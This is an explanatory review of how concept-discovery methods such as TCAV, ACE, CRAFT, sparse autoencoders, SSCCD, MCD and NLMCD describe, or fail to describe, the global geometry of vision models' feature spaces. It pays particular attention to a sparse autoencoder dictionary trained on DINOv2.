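# Do concept-discovery methods reveal the global geometry of a vision model's feature space?

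## What it would mean to know the shape of a feature space

Concept discovery methods describe the internals of a trained neural network in terms that people recognise. For a vision model, they produce a list of thousands of concepts, such as rabbit ears, cast shadows and vertical edges, each corresponding to a direction or a cluster among the model's internal activations. Researchers use these lists to explain a model's behaviour and sometimes to change it. Even if every entry is correct, the list may not show how the concepts relate to one another.

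### From an image to a list of concepts

A vision model passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which represents the image as one or more vectors of numbers called activations. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so the activations for a million images form a cloud of points in that space. The space and the cloud together make up the layer's feature space, and the shape of the feature space is the shape of the cloud.

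Research on this question often uses three models. InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, is a convolutional network (it slides small filters across the image) that classifies photographs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, and developers now use its activations for tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation. DINOv3 is Meta's 2025 successor to DINOv2, also trained without labels.

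A vision transformer cuts the image into fixed-size patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token, which every layer then updates. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a version of DINOv2 with 261 tokens per image and 768 numbers per token. Of these tokens, 256 represent patches, and the other five, a summary token and four "registers", correspond to the whole image.

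In this field, a concept is a recurring pattern in activations that someone can match to something in images, such as an ear or a shadow. Researchers find concepts with a featurizer, a method that breaks activations into parts. The most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the vision model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Its decoder then adds up vectors called atoms, weighted by these coefficients, to give $zD$, where the dictionary $D$ is the set of atoms. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error $\|x - zD\|^2$ while keeping the number of non-zero coefficients low. A person or another model then looks at the image patches on which an atom fires and labels the atom.

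Fel, Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million images, allowing eight active atoms per token. The reconstructions accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the original activations, so eight atoms are enough to approximate a token fairly well. The dictionary gives each atom's direction in feature space, and the code shows which atoms are active, how often and how strongly.

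### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for expecting activations to come apart this way is the linear representation hypothesis, the view that an activation is a sparse sum of nearly orthogonal directions, one for each concept. Fel, Wang and colleagues write it as $a = zD$, for an activation $a$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $c$ unit-length atoms, under three conditions:

1. There are many more atoms than dimensions: $c \gg d$.
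2. The atoms are nearly orthogonal: $\max_{i \neq j} |D_i D_j^\top| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
3. The code is sparse: at most $k$ coefficients are non-zero, with $k \ll c$.

The conditions depend on each other. A 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Any two almost perpendicular atoms interfere slightly, and sparsity keeps the total interference small because eight atoms at a time interfere far less than eight thousand would. The DINOv2 dictionary has about 42 atoms per dimension. Good reconstruction at the chosen $c$ and $k$ is some evidence for the hypothesis, but because the researcher picks both before training, near-orthogonality is the only condition that could have failed in this dictionary.

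Researchers do not agree on what the linear representation hypothesis is. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025 alone, and complain that the field has not consistently treated the hypothesis as something evidence could refute. They separate a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and they list several, mostly from language models. In one from DINOv2, closeness to a central point fits handwritten digits better than a direction does. The weak version is much harder to refute and so less informative. Test results can also depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout of "black or white"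 for each square reached only 62–75% accuracy, while a readout of "mine or yours" reached 99%.

A second ambiguity bears more directly on shape. Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that "linear" had come to cover two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features add together and scale with intensity. A ring of directions for the days of the week contradicts the first claim but may well satisfy the second. Even the contradiction is open to dispute, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional.

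If the three-condition version were exactly true, though, the labels and firing records would describe the feature space almost completely, because any nearly orthogonal placement of the atoms would work as well as any other. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues against that consequence with a thought experiment. A colleague is given a perfect list of features and a perfect record of when each one fires, then asked to copy the space. If the colleague places the vectors arbitrarily, the copy loses information that the original network could use. Providing the dictionary itself fixes the copy, but the dictionary is a giant table of numbers that neither person understands.

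The post's main example is that language models place the days of the week on a circle in the right order, which no condition of the hypothesis requires. Researchers have so far found only the shapes that are easy to plot, and the post infers from this that such structure is everywhere. This is a reason to look further, but it does not establish what anyone would find.

### Five questions about the whole space

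What the list leaves out is global geometry, and it helps to split that into questions that different measurements can answer.

1. How many dimensions does each concept have? A concept that is only more or less present needs one. An edge has an orientation as well as a strength, and needs more.
2. How do the concepts lie relative to one another: which are close, which are opposed, which share a subspace?
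3. Which regions connect, so that one can pass between them without leaving the occupied points, and do any of the routes close into loops?
4. How far apart are two points along the data? On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the circle.
5. How do the parts combine into one activation? If they simply add, the space is a Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each of several sets.

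Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A line segment and a ring are both one-dimensional, but only the ring closes. Stretching the ring into a long, thin ellipse changes the distances between its points but leaves it closed. Someone who had mapped the shape of each individual concept would still not know whether an activation for a brown rabbit is the sum of a point for brown and a point for rabbit.

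The word "global" has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In explainable AI, a global explanation describes how a model treats a class across all images, while a local explanation covers a single image. A global explanation of "rabbit" might list the few concepts that count most towards that label without showing where those concepts lie in the feature space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to concept manifolds, which are curved, low-dimensional sets of activations along which one concept varies continuously. An SAE captures a manifold globally when one small group of atoms spans all of it, and locally when different atoms each cover a part, which the paper calls tiling. Both terms concern a single concept, so an SAE could capture every manifold globally without revealing how the manifolds are arranged.

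### Eight detectors on a ring

An example with eight edge detectors shows how labels and firing records can fail to determine a shape, and what it takes for them to succeed. The detectors have preferred orientations at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. The edges need a bright side and a dark side to make all eight orientations distinct, because a plain line looks the same after half a turn, which is why *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) gives orientation-tuned neurons a range of only 180°.

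If each detector fires only within 22.5° of its centre, every edge sets off exactly one detector, apart from edges exactly on a boundary. A record of a million images then lists one detector per image, and provides no evidence that 45° is closer to 90° than to 270°. The activations behind the record might form a ring, a line with a break between 315° and 0°, or eight separate clusters. Anyone who reads the labels "45°" and "90°" will picture a ring because they already know how angles are arranged, but the labels don't show whether the model's activations are arranged the same way.

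If each detector fires within 40° of its centre, neighbouring ranges overlap by 35°, while ranges two steps apart are separated by a 10° gap. Linking every two detectors that ever fire together therefore gives a closed chain of eight, from 0° to 45° and onwards to 315° and back to 0°. This recovers the ring without using labels or measuring angles.

This relies on the Nerve Lemma, which *What can topology tell us about the neural code?* (Curto, 2016) explains for neuroscientists. If a set of firing ranges covers a space, and every overlap among them is a single piece that can shrink to a point, then the pattern of overlaps has the same connections and holes as the space itself. In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) tested this on simulated place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. They simulated 70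 cells in arenas with zero to four holes and computed the hole structure from co-firing alone. The result was correct almost every time with little noise, and in more than half the trials when 10% of each cell's spikes were in the wrong place. When they shuffled the data by pooling cells from different arenas, every trial produced higher-dimensional holes that no flat arena could have. This control shows that the method does not produce a plausible floor plan from every input.

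Their method assumes that firing ranges are stable, convex and of similar size, though they found that it tolerates a good deal of variation in size. The atoms of an SAE aren't guaranteed to meet any of these conditions. If the eight detectors were widened past 90° on either side, opposite ones would overlap in two separate places and the lemma would no longer apply. A detector that ignores which side of the edge is bright also violates the convexity assumption, because it fires on two separate stretches of the ring. Real networks have such units. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) discusses curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 whose responses repeat after 180°, alongside others that distinguish the full 360°.

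In the simplest version of the example, the dictionary alone is enough to reveal the ring. If the ring lies flat in a plane and each atom points at its own detector's place on it, then neighbouring atoms are 45° apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Atoms two steps apart score 0, and opposite atoms score −1. But suppose instead that each atom has its own dimension, and that the code fades from one atom to the next as the edge turns. The activations still trace a closed loop, now bent through eight dimensions, and the co-firing record is unchanged. Every pair of atoms now has a cosine similarity of exactly 0, so the angles between them no longer reveal the ring. Only this second dictionary meets the hypothesis's condition of near-orthogonality.

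Something like this happens in practice, at least in a language model. Bhalla and colleagues took three atoms each for colours, days of the week and temperature from SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested which similarity measures would sort the nine into the right groups. Co-firing sorted them cleanly, but the angles between atoms did not. Nine atoms make a small test, but it is enough to show that we can't assume the angles between atoms reveal which ones belong together.

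### What depends on the answer

One practical reason to know the shape is steering, in which a researcher changes an activation partway through the network to change the output. The usual technique adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If the activations from real inputs lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points that no real input produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Along a curve fitted to the activations, the model's answer moved through the days in order, whereas along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent.

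Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a pictorial version, using a small model that predicts the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, while steering in a straight line produced garbled frames and sometimes put the car somewhere else entirely. This is a toy example in which the model only has to represent the car's position, and neither experiment used InceptionV1 or a DINO model. A straight line leaves a curved set in any feature space, but how badly a given network handles the points in between has to be measured.

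Knowing the shape also bears on whether to trust a labelled list as a description of the model. The same Goodfire article shows a curve in a language model's activations along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". It then lists the 23 SAE atoms that rebuild the curve, with their automatic labels. The labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", one for the word "correlation" and one for human evolutionary history, but none mentions rhyme. Each label may be a fair description of the inputs on which its atom fires, yet someone auditing the model from the list would not learn that it represents rhyme. A concept's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

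## What direction-based and cluster-based methods report

The form of a concept-discovery method's output limits the shapes it can describe. For example, a method that returns one vector for "striped" represents the concept as one-dimensional, however the striped activations are arranged. Judging a claim about a concept's shape therefore requires knowing which parts of the claim came from the activations and which parts the method's designers fixed in advance.

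### One direction per concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in which the researcher chooses the concept. To study "striped", they collect striped images (30 can be enough) and random ones, and record the network's activations for both sets at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and use the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's vector, $v$.

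TCAV then measures whether the concept matters to a class such as "zebra". If $h(a)$ is the network's zebra score for an activation $a$, then $S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$ is the rate at which the score rises as $a$ moves along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S$ is positive. Even two random sets of images will yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In InceptionV1 and one of its successors, they found that stripes mattered to the zebra class and red to the fire engine class.

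This shows that a direction affects the output. But the method would return a single vector whether the striped images formed a line, a ring or two separate clumps on the same side of the boundary. The angle between two concepts' TCAV vectors does give some information about how the concepts are arranged. Kim and colleagues report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from orthogonal. But these angles are hard to interpret, because the direction that best detects a concept is generally not the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

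Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) build on this distinction in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. Suppose an activation is $x = \alpha s + \beta d$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the concept, $s$ is its encoding direction and $\beta d$ is unrelated variation. A decoding direction $w$ recovers $\alpha$ as $w \cdot x$ if $w \cdot s = 1$ and $w \cdot d = 0$. If $s = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$, then $w = (1, -1)$, which is 45° away from $s$. Steering along $w$ as if it were the concept would also subtract $d$, because $w = 2s - d$. TCAV's vector is a decoding direction, so the angle between two such vectors depends partly on the unrelated variation that each classifier cancels out.

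Their method finds both directions without labels. It learns linear detectors that sort image patches into clusters by direction, with each patch belonging to only a few clusters. It then estimates each encoding direction as $\hat{s} = \mathrm{cov}(x, z)/\mathrm{var}(z)$, where $z = w \cdot x$. This is the average change in the activation $x$ per unit change in the detector's output $z$. Another training term aligns the detectors' uncertainty with uncertainty in the network's predictions, to favour concepts that influence the output. On synthetic data with known directions, the method recovered the true pairs. On real vision networks, its directions often scored substantially better on interpretability than those from principal component analysis (PCA) or non-negative matrix factorisation.

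These are good results for directions, but the synthetic concepts were directions by construction, and a high interpretability score on a real network doesn't establish that a concept has only one dimension. Directions are still a practical place to start, even for someone who expects most concepts to be curved. A linear classifier is quick to train, a single linear layer on a network's later activations solves many semantic tasks well, and directions scale, as the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 atoms shows.

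### Clusters and sums

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which removes the need to choose concepts in advance. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network and groups the resulting activations with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres. It then discards outliers and scores the remaining clusters with TCAV. In photographs of police vans, for example, asphalt forms a cluster because it appears in almost every image, while grass that appears in only one is discarded. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains that the centre of each cluster serves as the concept's vector. The interactive tool *ConceptExplainer* (2022) runs ACE by default on 50 images per class, cuts each at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments) and looks for ten clusters.

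K-means assumes that activations form compact clumps, and the user chooses how many. If the activations formed a ring, k-means would cut it into arcs and report their centres, but the output wouldn't show that the arcs join up. ACE also resizes each image segment and pads it to the size of a full image. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) objects that this produces artificial inputs and discards the segment's scale. The clusters may therefore describe activations that ordinary photographs never produce.

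*CRAFT* (2022) represents each activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors instead of assigning it to a cluster. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) sets out, the method takes random crops of the images and stacks their activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates $A$ by $UW^\top$, where neither $U$ nor $W$ may contain negative numbers. The columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, and $U$ holds the amount of each concept in each crop. For a new image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that fit best. To break a concept down further, it repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer on images that contain the concept.

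A crop can now contain several concepts, whereas k-means allows only one. Each concept is still a single direction, and concepts can only be added together, so they cannot cancel each other out. The activations must also be non-negative, which is true after a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but not for the tokens of a transformer such as DINOv2.

### What an SAE's encoder can isolate

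SAEs keep the non-negative code but let atoms have negative entries. They have become the standard tool for vision transformers. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, trained six families of SAEs on three vision networks, including DINOv2. Most of the families differ in how the encoder selects the active atoms. The plain version applies a ReLU, JumpReLU zeroes any value below a threshold, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values.

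Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE's activation function determines which concepts it can find. In their account, the encoder computes $v = W^\top x + b$ and then moves $v$ to the nearest point in a set of permitted codes. For a ReLU, the set contains every non-negative code, and for TopK, only those with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The set determines the shape of the region in which an atom can fire. For an atom to represent one concept, that region must contain the concept's activations and little else. A ReLU atom fires wherever $w_j \cdot x + b_j > 0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A ReLU SAE can therefore isolate only concepts that a flat boundary separates from the rest, and the same is true of JumpReLU. A TopK atom fires only where its entry in $v$ is among the $k$ largest, so its region is a set of wedges, which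 suits concepts that differ in angle.

To test this, Hindupur and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset of clusters, some near the origin and some further out. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but any line with an inner cluster on one side also has parts of other clusters on that side. They scored each atom by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. The researchers then designed SpaDE, an encoder that measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points and converts these distances into coefficients that sum to 1. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters.

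TopK has a different weakness, its fixed number of active atoms. In a second synthetic test, with clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The DINOv2 dictionary uses eight active atoms for every token, however many dimensions the token's concepts have.

The evidence from a real vision model is more limited. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE had the most class-specific atoms, including perfect detectors for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. But these SAEs had only 200 atoms, and image classes are a coarse proxy for concepts. SpaDE also makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and in the two-dimensional test it split one cluster into two. The synthetic results show that two SAEs can give different results on the same activations because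 their encoders differ, but they don't show which encoder fits DINOv2 best.

### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues propose that all these methods return the same kind of object. ACE, CRAFT and SAEs each approximate a matrix of activations $A$ by $ZD$, with a dictionary $D$ and codes $Z$, and differ only in the constraints. In ACE, each row of $Z$ selects exactly one atom. In CRAFT, $Z$ and $D$ are both non-negative. In an SAE, $Z$ comes from the encoder and is sparse. Since the codes are never negative, every reconstruction lies in the cone

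$$C_D = \{\alpha^\top D : \alpha \ge 0\},$$

the set of all non-negative combinations of the atoms. Bhalla and colleagues draw a contrast with methods that treat concepts as points, whose reconstructions stay inside a bounded convex hull. SpaDE belongs with these, because its coefficients sum to 1.

Rocchi and colleagues use concept bottleneck models, rather than TCAV, as their supervised method. These models predict human-labelled concepts from the activations, then predict the class from those concepts alone. Each concept has a direction and a non-negative score, so a bottleneck model defines a cone, as an SAE does, and the two methods differ only in how they select the cone. A labelled concept is recoverable from an SAE if its direction $v$ lies in the SAE's cone. For each labelled concept, the researchers look for the sparse non-negative combination of SAE atoms closest to $v$. They define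 coverage as the share of the labelled directions' squared length that these combinations account for.

Coverage alone is a poor guide. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, a trained TopK SAE had a coverage of 0.01, while an untrained one with random atoms had 0.87, because randomly scattered atoms generate a very wide cone that comes close to almost any direction. A different measure ranked the two as expected. A linear map from the trained SAE's codes predicted 77% of the variance in the bottleneck model's concept scores, compared with 27% for the random one. The researchers conclude that one has to read several measures together. They also found that coverage differed greatly between encoders. On a dataset of bird photographs, also with DINOv2, it was 0.14 for TopK and 0.75 for JumpReLU, although they could only approximately match the SAEs' sparsity.

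The comparison has a further problem, because bottleneck models and SAEs return different kinds of directions. A bottleneck model takes the inner product of its concept directions with the activation, which makes them decoding directions. An SAE's atoms are encoding directions, since its decoder adds them up to reconstruct the activation. The two methods could therefore identify the same concept and still return different vectors for it.

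A cone is also a very coarse description of global geometry. It is convex, so it has no holes. If eight atoms are spaced evenly around a flat ring, their non-negative combinations fill the whole plane, and even their convex hull is a solid octagon. Two methods can therefore find exactly the same cone without either showing that the activations form a ring.

### Subspaces and curved clusters

SSCCD drops the assumption that a concept has one dimension. Its input is the activation at each location in a layer's output, for whatever images the user selects. It works in three steps:

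1. Write each activation as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Activations from the same low-dimensional subspace are the most economical ingredients, since two others are generally enough to build any vector in a plane.
2. Link activations that appear in each other's combinations, and divide the network of links into densely connected groups.
3. Run PCA on each group to estimate its dimension and find a basis.

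SSCCD returns a subspace for each concept and determines its dimension from the data. It compares two concepts by computing the principal angles $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ between their subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other, and each later angle is found the same way among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. The distance between the two concepts is $\sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$. On basketball photographs in VGG16, an older convolutional network, SSCCD found separate concepts for shirts, heads, the ball and the gym, while PCA's single directions missed the ball. Vielhaben and colleagues fixed the number of concepts at five, so the method did not discover that number.

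*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) presents their successor method, which splits every activation into one part per subspace plus a remainder, $\phi = \sum_l \phi^l$. In the last layer before a linear classifier with weights $w$, each concept contributes exactly $\phi^l \cdot w$ to the class score. In an experiment on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the researchers deleted image regions concept by concept, starting with the most relevant. With two variants that force concepts to be exactly orthogonal, accuracy stopped falling after the first deletion, which suggests that each had found only one relevant concept. Among the remaining methods, MCD without that constraint produced the steepest decline. Exact orthogonality is stricter than the near-orthogonality in the linear representation hypothesis, so this result does not refute the hypothesis.

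MCD allows several dimensions per concept but limits the number of concepts. Its subspaces together form a basis for the feature space, so their dimensions cannot add up to more than the layer's width, a limit that an SAE's dictionary does not have. The subspaces are also flat, so for a ring MCD would return the plane containing the ring. Newer tools, such as block-sparse featurizers and mixtures of factor analyzers, also allow several dimensions per concept.

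NLMCD (non-linear multi-dimensional concept discovery) also allows concepts to be curved. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a manifold of any shape and try to recover the connected pieces of the feature space. Density-based clustering is not feasible in the original 768 dimensions, so they first reduce these to at most 50 with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then finds dense regions, determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves isolated points as noise. Each activation receives a score between 0 and 1 for its membership in each cluster. The researchers applied NLMCD to four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, and found that the more supervised models had less structured activations.

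NLMCD comes closer than the other methods to showing which regions connect. But UMAP can distort the gaps between groups, so two clusters in the compressed data may be one piece in the original. NLMCD represents each concept as a cloud of points, with no formula for its shape, and does not test for loops. It is also harder to scale. The researchers used a quarter of ImageNet's training images and a single pooled patch token from each.

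### One vector per image

A more direct way to check whether one vector is enough for a concept is to fit many vectors and compare them. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) did this in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. For each image, they take a mask that marks the concept, such as the outline of a car, and find the weights $v$ for which the weighted sum of the layer's channels best reproduces the mask. Earlier methods fit one $v$ to the whole dataset, which the researchers say averages out smaller sub-concepts even with only 50 to 100 images.

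The researchers tested six networks, three of them transformer-based, on photographs of people, vehicles and animals. They clustered the vectors for "car" hierarchically, merging the closest ones step by step. The two object detectors had separate groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the near and mid-distance groups, perhaps because they had trained on images with one large object. Vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped, partly because of labelling errors and partly because "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers. When the researchers clustered all the categories together, the share of vectors that belonged to their cluster's majority category ranged from 0.22 to 0.61 on the harder of two datasets, depending on the network and layer.

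They also fitted mixtures of Gaussians, which describe a cloud of points as several overlapping blobs. Many concepts needed more than one blob, and blobs from different concepts often overlapped. They fitted these mixtures after UMAP had reduced the vectors to two dimensions, so the number of blobs is weak evidence about the original space. The hierarchical clusters are stronger evidence because they came from the full vectors.

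Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a single global vector is often too simple, because it assumes that all examples of a concept gather around one centre. Their comparison suggests that how much this matters depends on the purpose. Sub-cluster averages only matched or slightly beat a conventionally trained global vector at marking out the concept in images, even though the researchers used the best-matching sub-cluster. One vector is therefore nearly as good for finding cars, but it doesn't show that near and distant cars differ.

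It's less clear that the sub-concepts are real divisions in the feature space. Distance from the camera is continuous, hierarchical clustering will divide any cloud of points, and the researchers chose by hand where to cut the tree for "car". Near, middle and far could be three sections of one continuous curve. Each vector also separates an object from its particular background, as the researchers acknowledge, so a cat on a sofa and a cat beside a dog may get different vectors even if the network represents the cats identically. The spread of the vectors is therefore an imperfect measure of the spread of the concept's activations.

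### The methods against the five questions

In the table, "assumed" marks an answer that the method's design fixes in advance. None of the methods measures distance along the data.

| Method | Dimensions of each concept | How concepts lie | Which regions connect | Distance along the data | How parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV (2017) | One, assumed | Angles between decoding directions | No answer | No answer | No answer |
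| ACE (2019) | None: a centre point | Distances between centres | No answer; cuts the data into $k$ groups | No answer | One concept per segment, assumed |
| CRAFT (2022) | One, assumed | Angles between concept vectors | No answer | No answer | Non-negative sum, assumed |
| SSCCD (2022) | Estimated | Principal angles between subspaces | No answer | No answer | One concept per activation when clustering, assumed |
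| MCD (2023) | Estimated | Principal angles between subspaces | No answer | No answer | Sum of one part per subspace, assumed |
| Local concept embeddings (2023) | No answer; finds sub-clusters | Overlap and distance between sets of vectors | Suggests groups, but not whether they join | No answer | No answer |
| NLMCD (2024) | Estimated for each cluster | Similarity of membership scores | Separate pieces, subject to UMAP's distortion | No answer | No answer |
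| Encoding-decoding pairs (2025) | One, assumed | Angles between encoding directions | No answer | No answer | Sum of concepts and unrelated variation, assumed |
| SAEs (current standard) | One per atom, assumed | Angles between atoms, and co-firing | Only indirectly, through co-firing | No answer | Sparse non-negative sum, assumed |

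## What the arrangement of a learned dictionary shows

The dictionary of a trained SAE is the easiest way to see how a model's concepts lie relative to one another. Its atoms are vectors in the feature space, so researchers can measure the angles between them without running another image through the model. It is harder to tell how much of the arrangement comes from the model and how much from the SAE's training.

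### Cosines, singular values and baselines

The usual procedure starts by scaling every atom to length 1. The matrix $DD^\top$ then contains the cosine similarity of every pair of atoms. A dictionary of 32,000 atoms has about 512 million distinct pairs. A cosine near 1 means two atoms point in almost the same direction, and a cosine near −1 means they point in almost opposite directions.

The singular values of the dictionary, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, describe how the atoms as a group are spread across the space. Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the atoms' total squared length along one of a set of perpendicular axes. The singular values are all equal if the atoms spread evenly, and they fall quickly if the atoms crowd into a few dimensions. A third matrix, $Z^\top Z$, is computed from the codes, and its entry for two atoms is large when they often fire strongly on the same token.

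These numbers are hard to interpret without a null baseline. Random unit vectors in 768 dimensions have pairwise cosines centred on 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. A Grassmannian frame is the arrangement that makes the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms as small as possible. Fel, Wang and colleagues computed an approximate one for 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, and its largest cosine was 0.066. In a random dictionary of the same size, the largest would be roughly 0.2.

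The cosines and the singular values are not independent evidence, because of an identity that appears in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026). For $c$ unit-length atoms, the mean squared cosine between distinct atoms is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4 - c}{c(c-1)}.$$

The squares $\sigma_i^2$ always add up to $c$, so the mean squared cosine rises as they become less equal. A dictionary with steeply falling singular values therefore has a larger mean squared cosine. Beyond that, the individual cosines show only where the similarity lies, whether in a few tight clusters or thinly across all pairs.

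### The DINOv2 dictionary

Fel, Wang and colleagues conducted the fullest study of this kind for a vision model, comparing their DINOv2 dictionary with both baselines. Most pairs of atoms had cosines near zero, but the distribution had heavier tails than the random baseline, and some atoms formed tight clusters. The singular values also fell faster than in either baseline. The dictionary was therefore further than random vectors would be from a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement we would expect under the linear representation hypothesis if the model packed its concepts as efficiently as possible.

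A few pairs of atoms were almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts, left and right, and vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs violate the strict near-orthogonality condition, which limits the absolute cosine of every pair. Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret each pair as two ends of one axis. That fits how SAEs work, because their codes cannot contain negative numbers, so an SAE needs two atoms for an axis along which activations vary in both directions. For vertical and horizontal lines, though, a ring would fit equally well. A line looks the same after half a turn, so vertical sits directly opposite horizontal on a ring of line orientations. The two atoms alone don't show whether the diagonal orientations lie on a straight line between them or on a curve.

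The researchers also asked which atoms different tasks use. They used linear probes for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Each probe is a single linear layer that predicts the task's output from the activations. For a probe with weights $W$, replacing the activations with $ZD$ gives the output $Z(DW^\top)$. An atom's importance to an output is then its average coefficient multiplied by its inner product with that output's weights.

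For each task, the 100 most important atoms resembled one another more than 100 random atoms did, and their singular values fell faster, especially for segmentation and depth. The 50 most important atoms for segmentation all fired along the outlines of objects. Depth estimation used atoms for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, which the researchers told apart by blurring, warping and filtering the images. Classification used the widest range of atoms, including "Elsewhere" atoms, which fire all over an image except on the object but stop firing if the object is removed. A heatmap of such an atom would wrongly suggest that it detects background.

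Some of the similarity among each task's atoms comes from how they were selected, since atoms that all have a large inner product with the same probe weights must partly resemble one another. In a random dictionary, choosing the best 100 of 32,000 atoms for a single output would raise their average cosine similarity by only about 0.01, but the effect could be larger in a dictionary whose atoms are clustered. Ranking the atoms against random probes would be a fairer comparison than drawing random atoms.

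Three atoms fired weakly across the whole dataset rather than sparsely, and indicated whether a token came from the left, right or bottom of the image. If they are active on nearly every token, they leave about five of the eight active atoms for everything else. Fel, Wang and colleagues also measured position without the dictionary, by training linear decoders at each layer. The decoders could recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed. In the final layers, the directions that encode position lay in a plane, so the dictionary uses three separate atoms for something that has only two dimensions there.

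The eigenvalues of the co-activation matrix $Z^\top Z$ fell smoothly, without the gaps that distinct groups of atoms would produce. They lay between those of two baselines, a random matrix with the same sparsity and a shuffled copy of the real one. Atoms that fired together were only slightly more likely to point in similar directions ($r = 0.28$ between co-activation and cosine, $R^2 = 0.08$). From these results, the researchers concluded that DINOv2's activations have more organisation than a sparse sum of near-orthogonal directions, and they proposed a Minkowski sum of convex shapes instead.

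### What SAE training contributes

The baselines show that the dictionary is uneven, but not why. Fel, Wang and colleagues raise one possible explanation. SAE training minimises squared error, so if activations have ten times the variance along one axis as along another, ignoring the first axis adds ten times as much error. Training will therefore place more atoms along that axis. An SAE trained on featureless Gaussian noise with DINOv2's covariance would do the same, and its dictionary would probably also have falling singular values and clustered atoms. Using that dictionary as a baseline would separate the effect of concepts from the effect of variance.

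In a footnote, Fel, Wang and colleagues also question the correlation between co-activation and cosine. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(Z^\top Z\, D D^\top) = \|ZD\|_F^2 \approx \|A\|_F^2,$$

where $A$ is the matrix of activations. This is always positive, so the researchers suggest that a positive correlation may be built into any method that reconstructs activations linearly. The argument isn't a proof, because the sum also pairs each atom with itself, and those terms could account for all of it. Still, an $r$ of 0.28 is weak evidence about DINOv2 until someone has measured $r$ for an SAE trained on noise.

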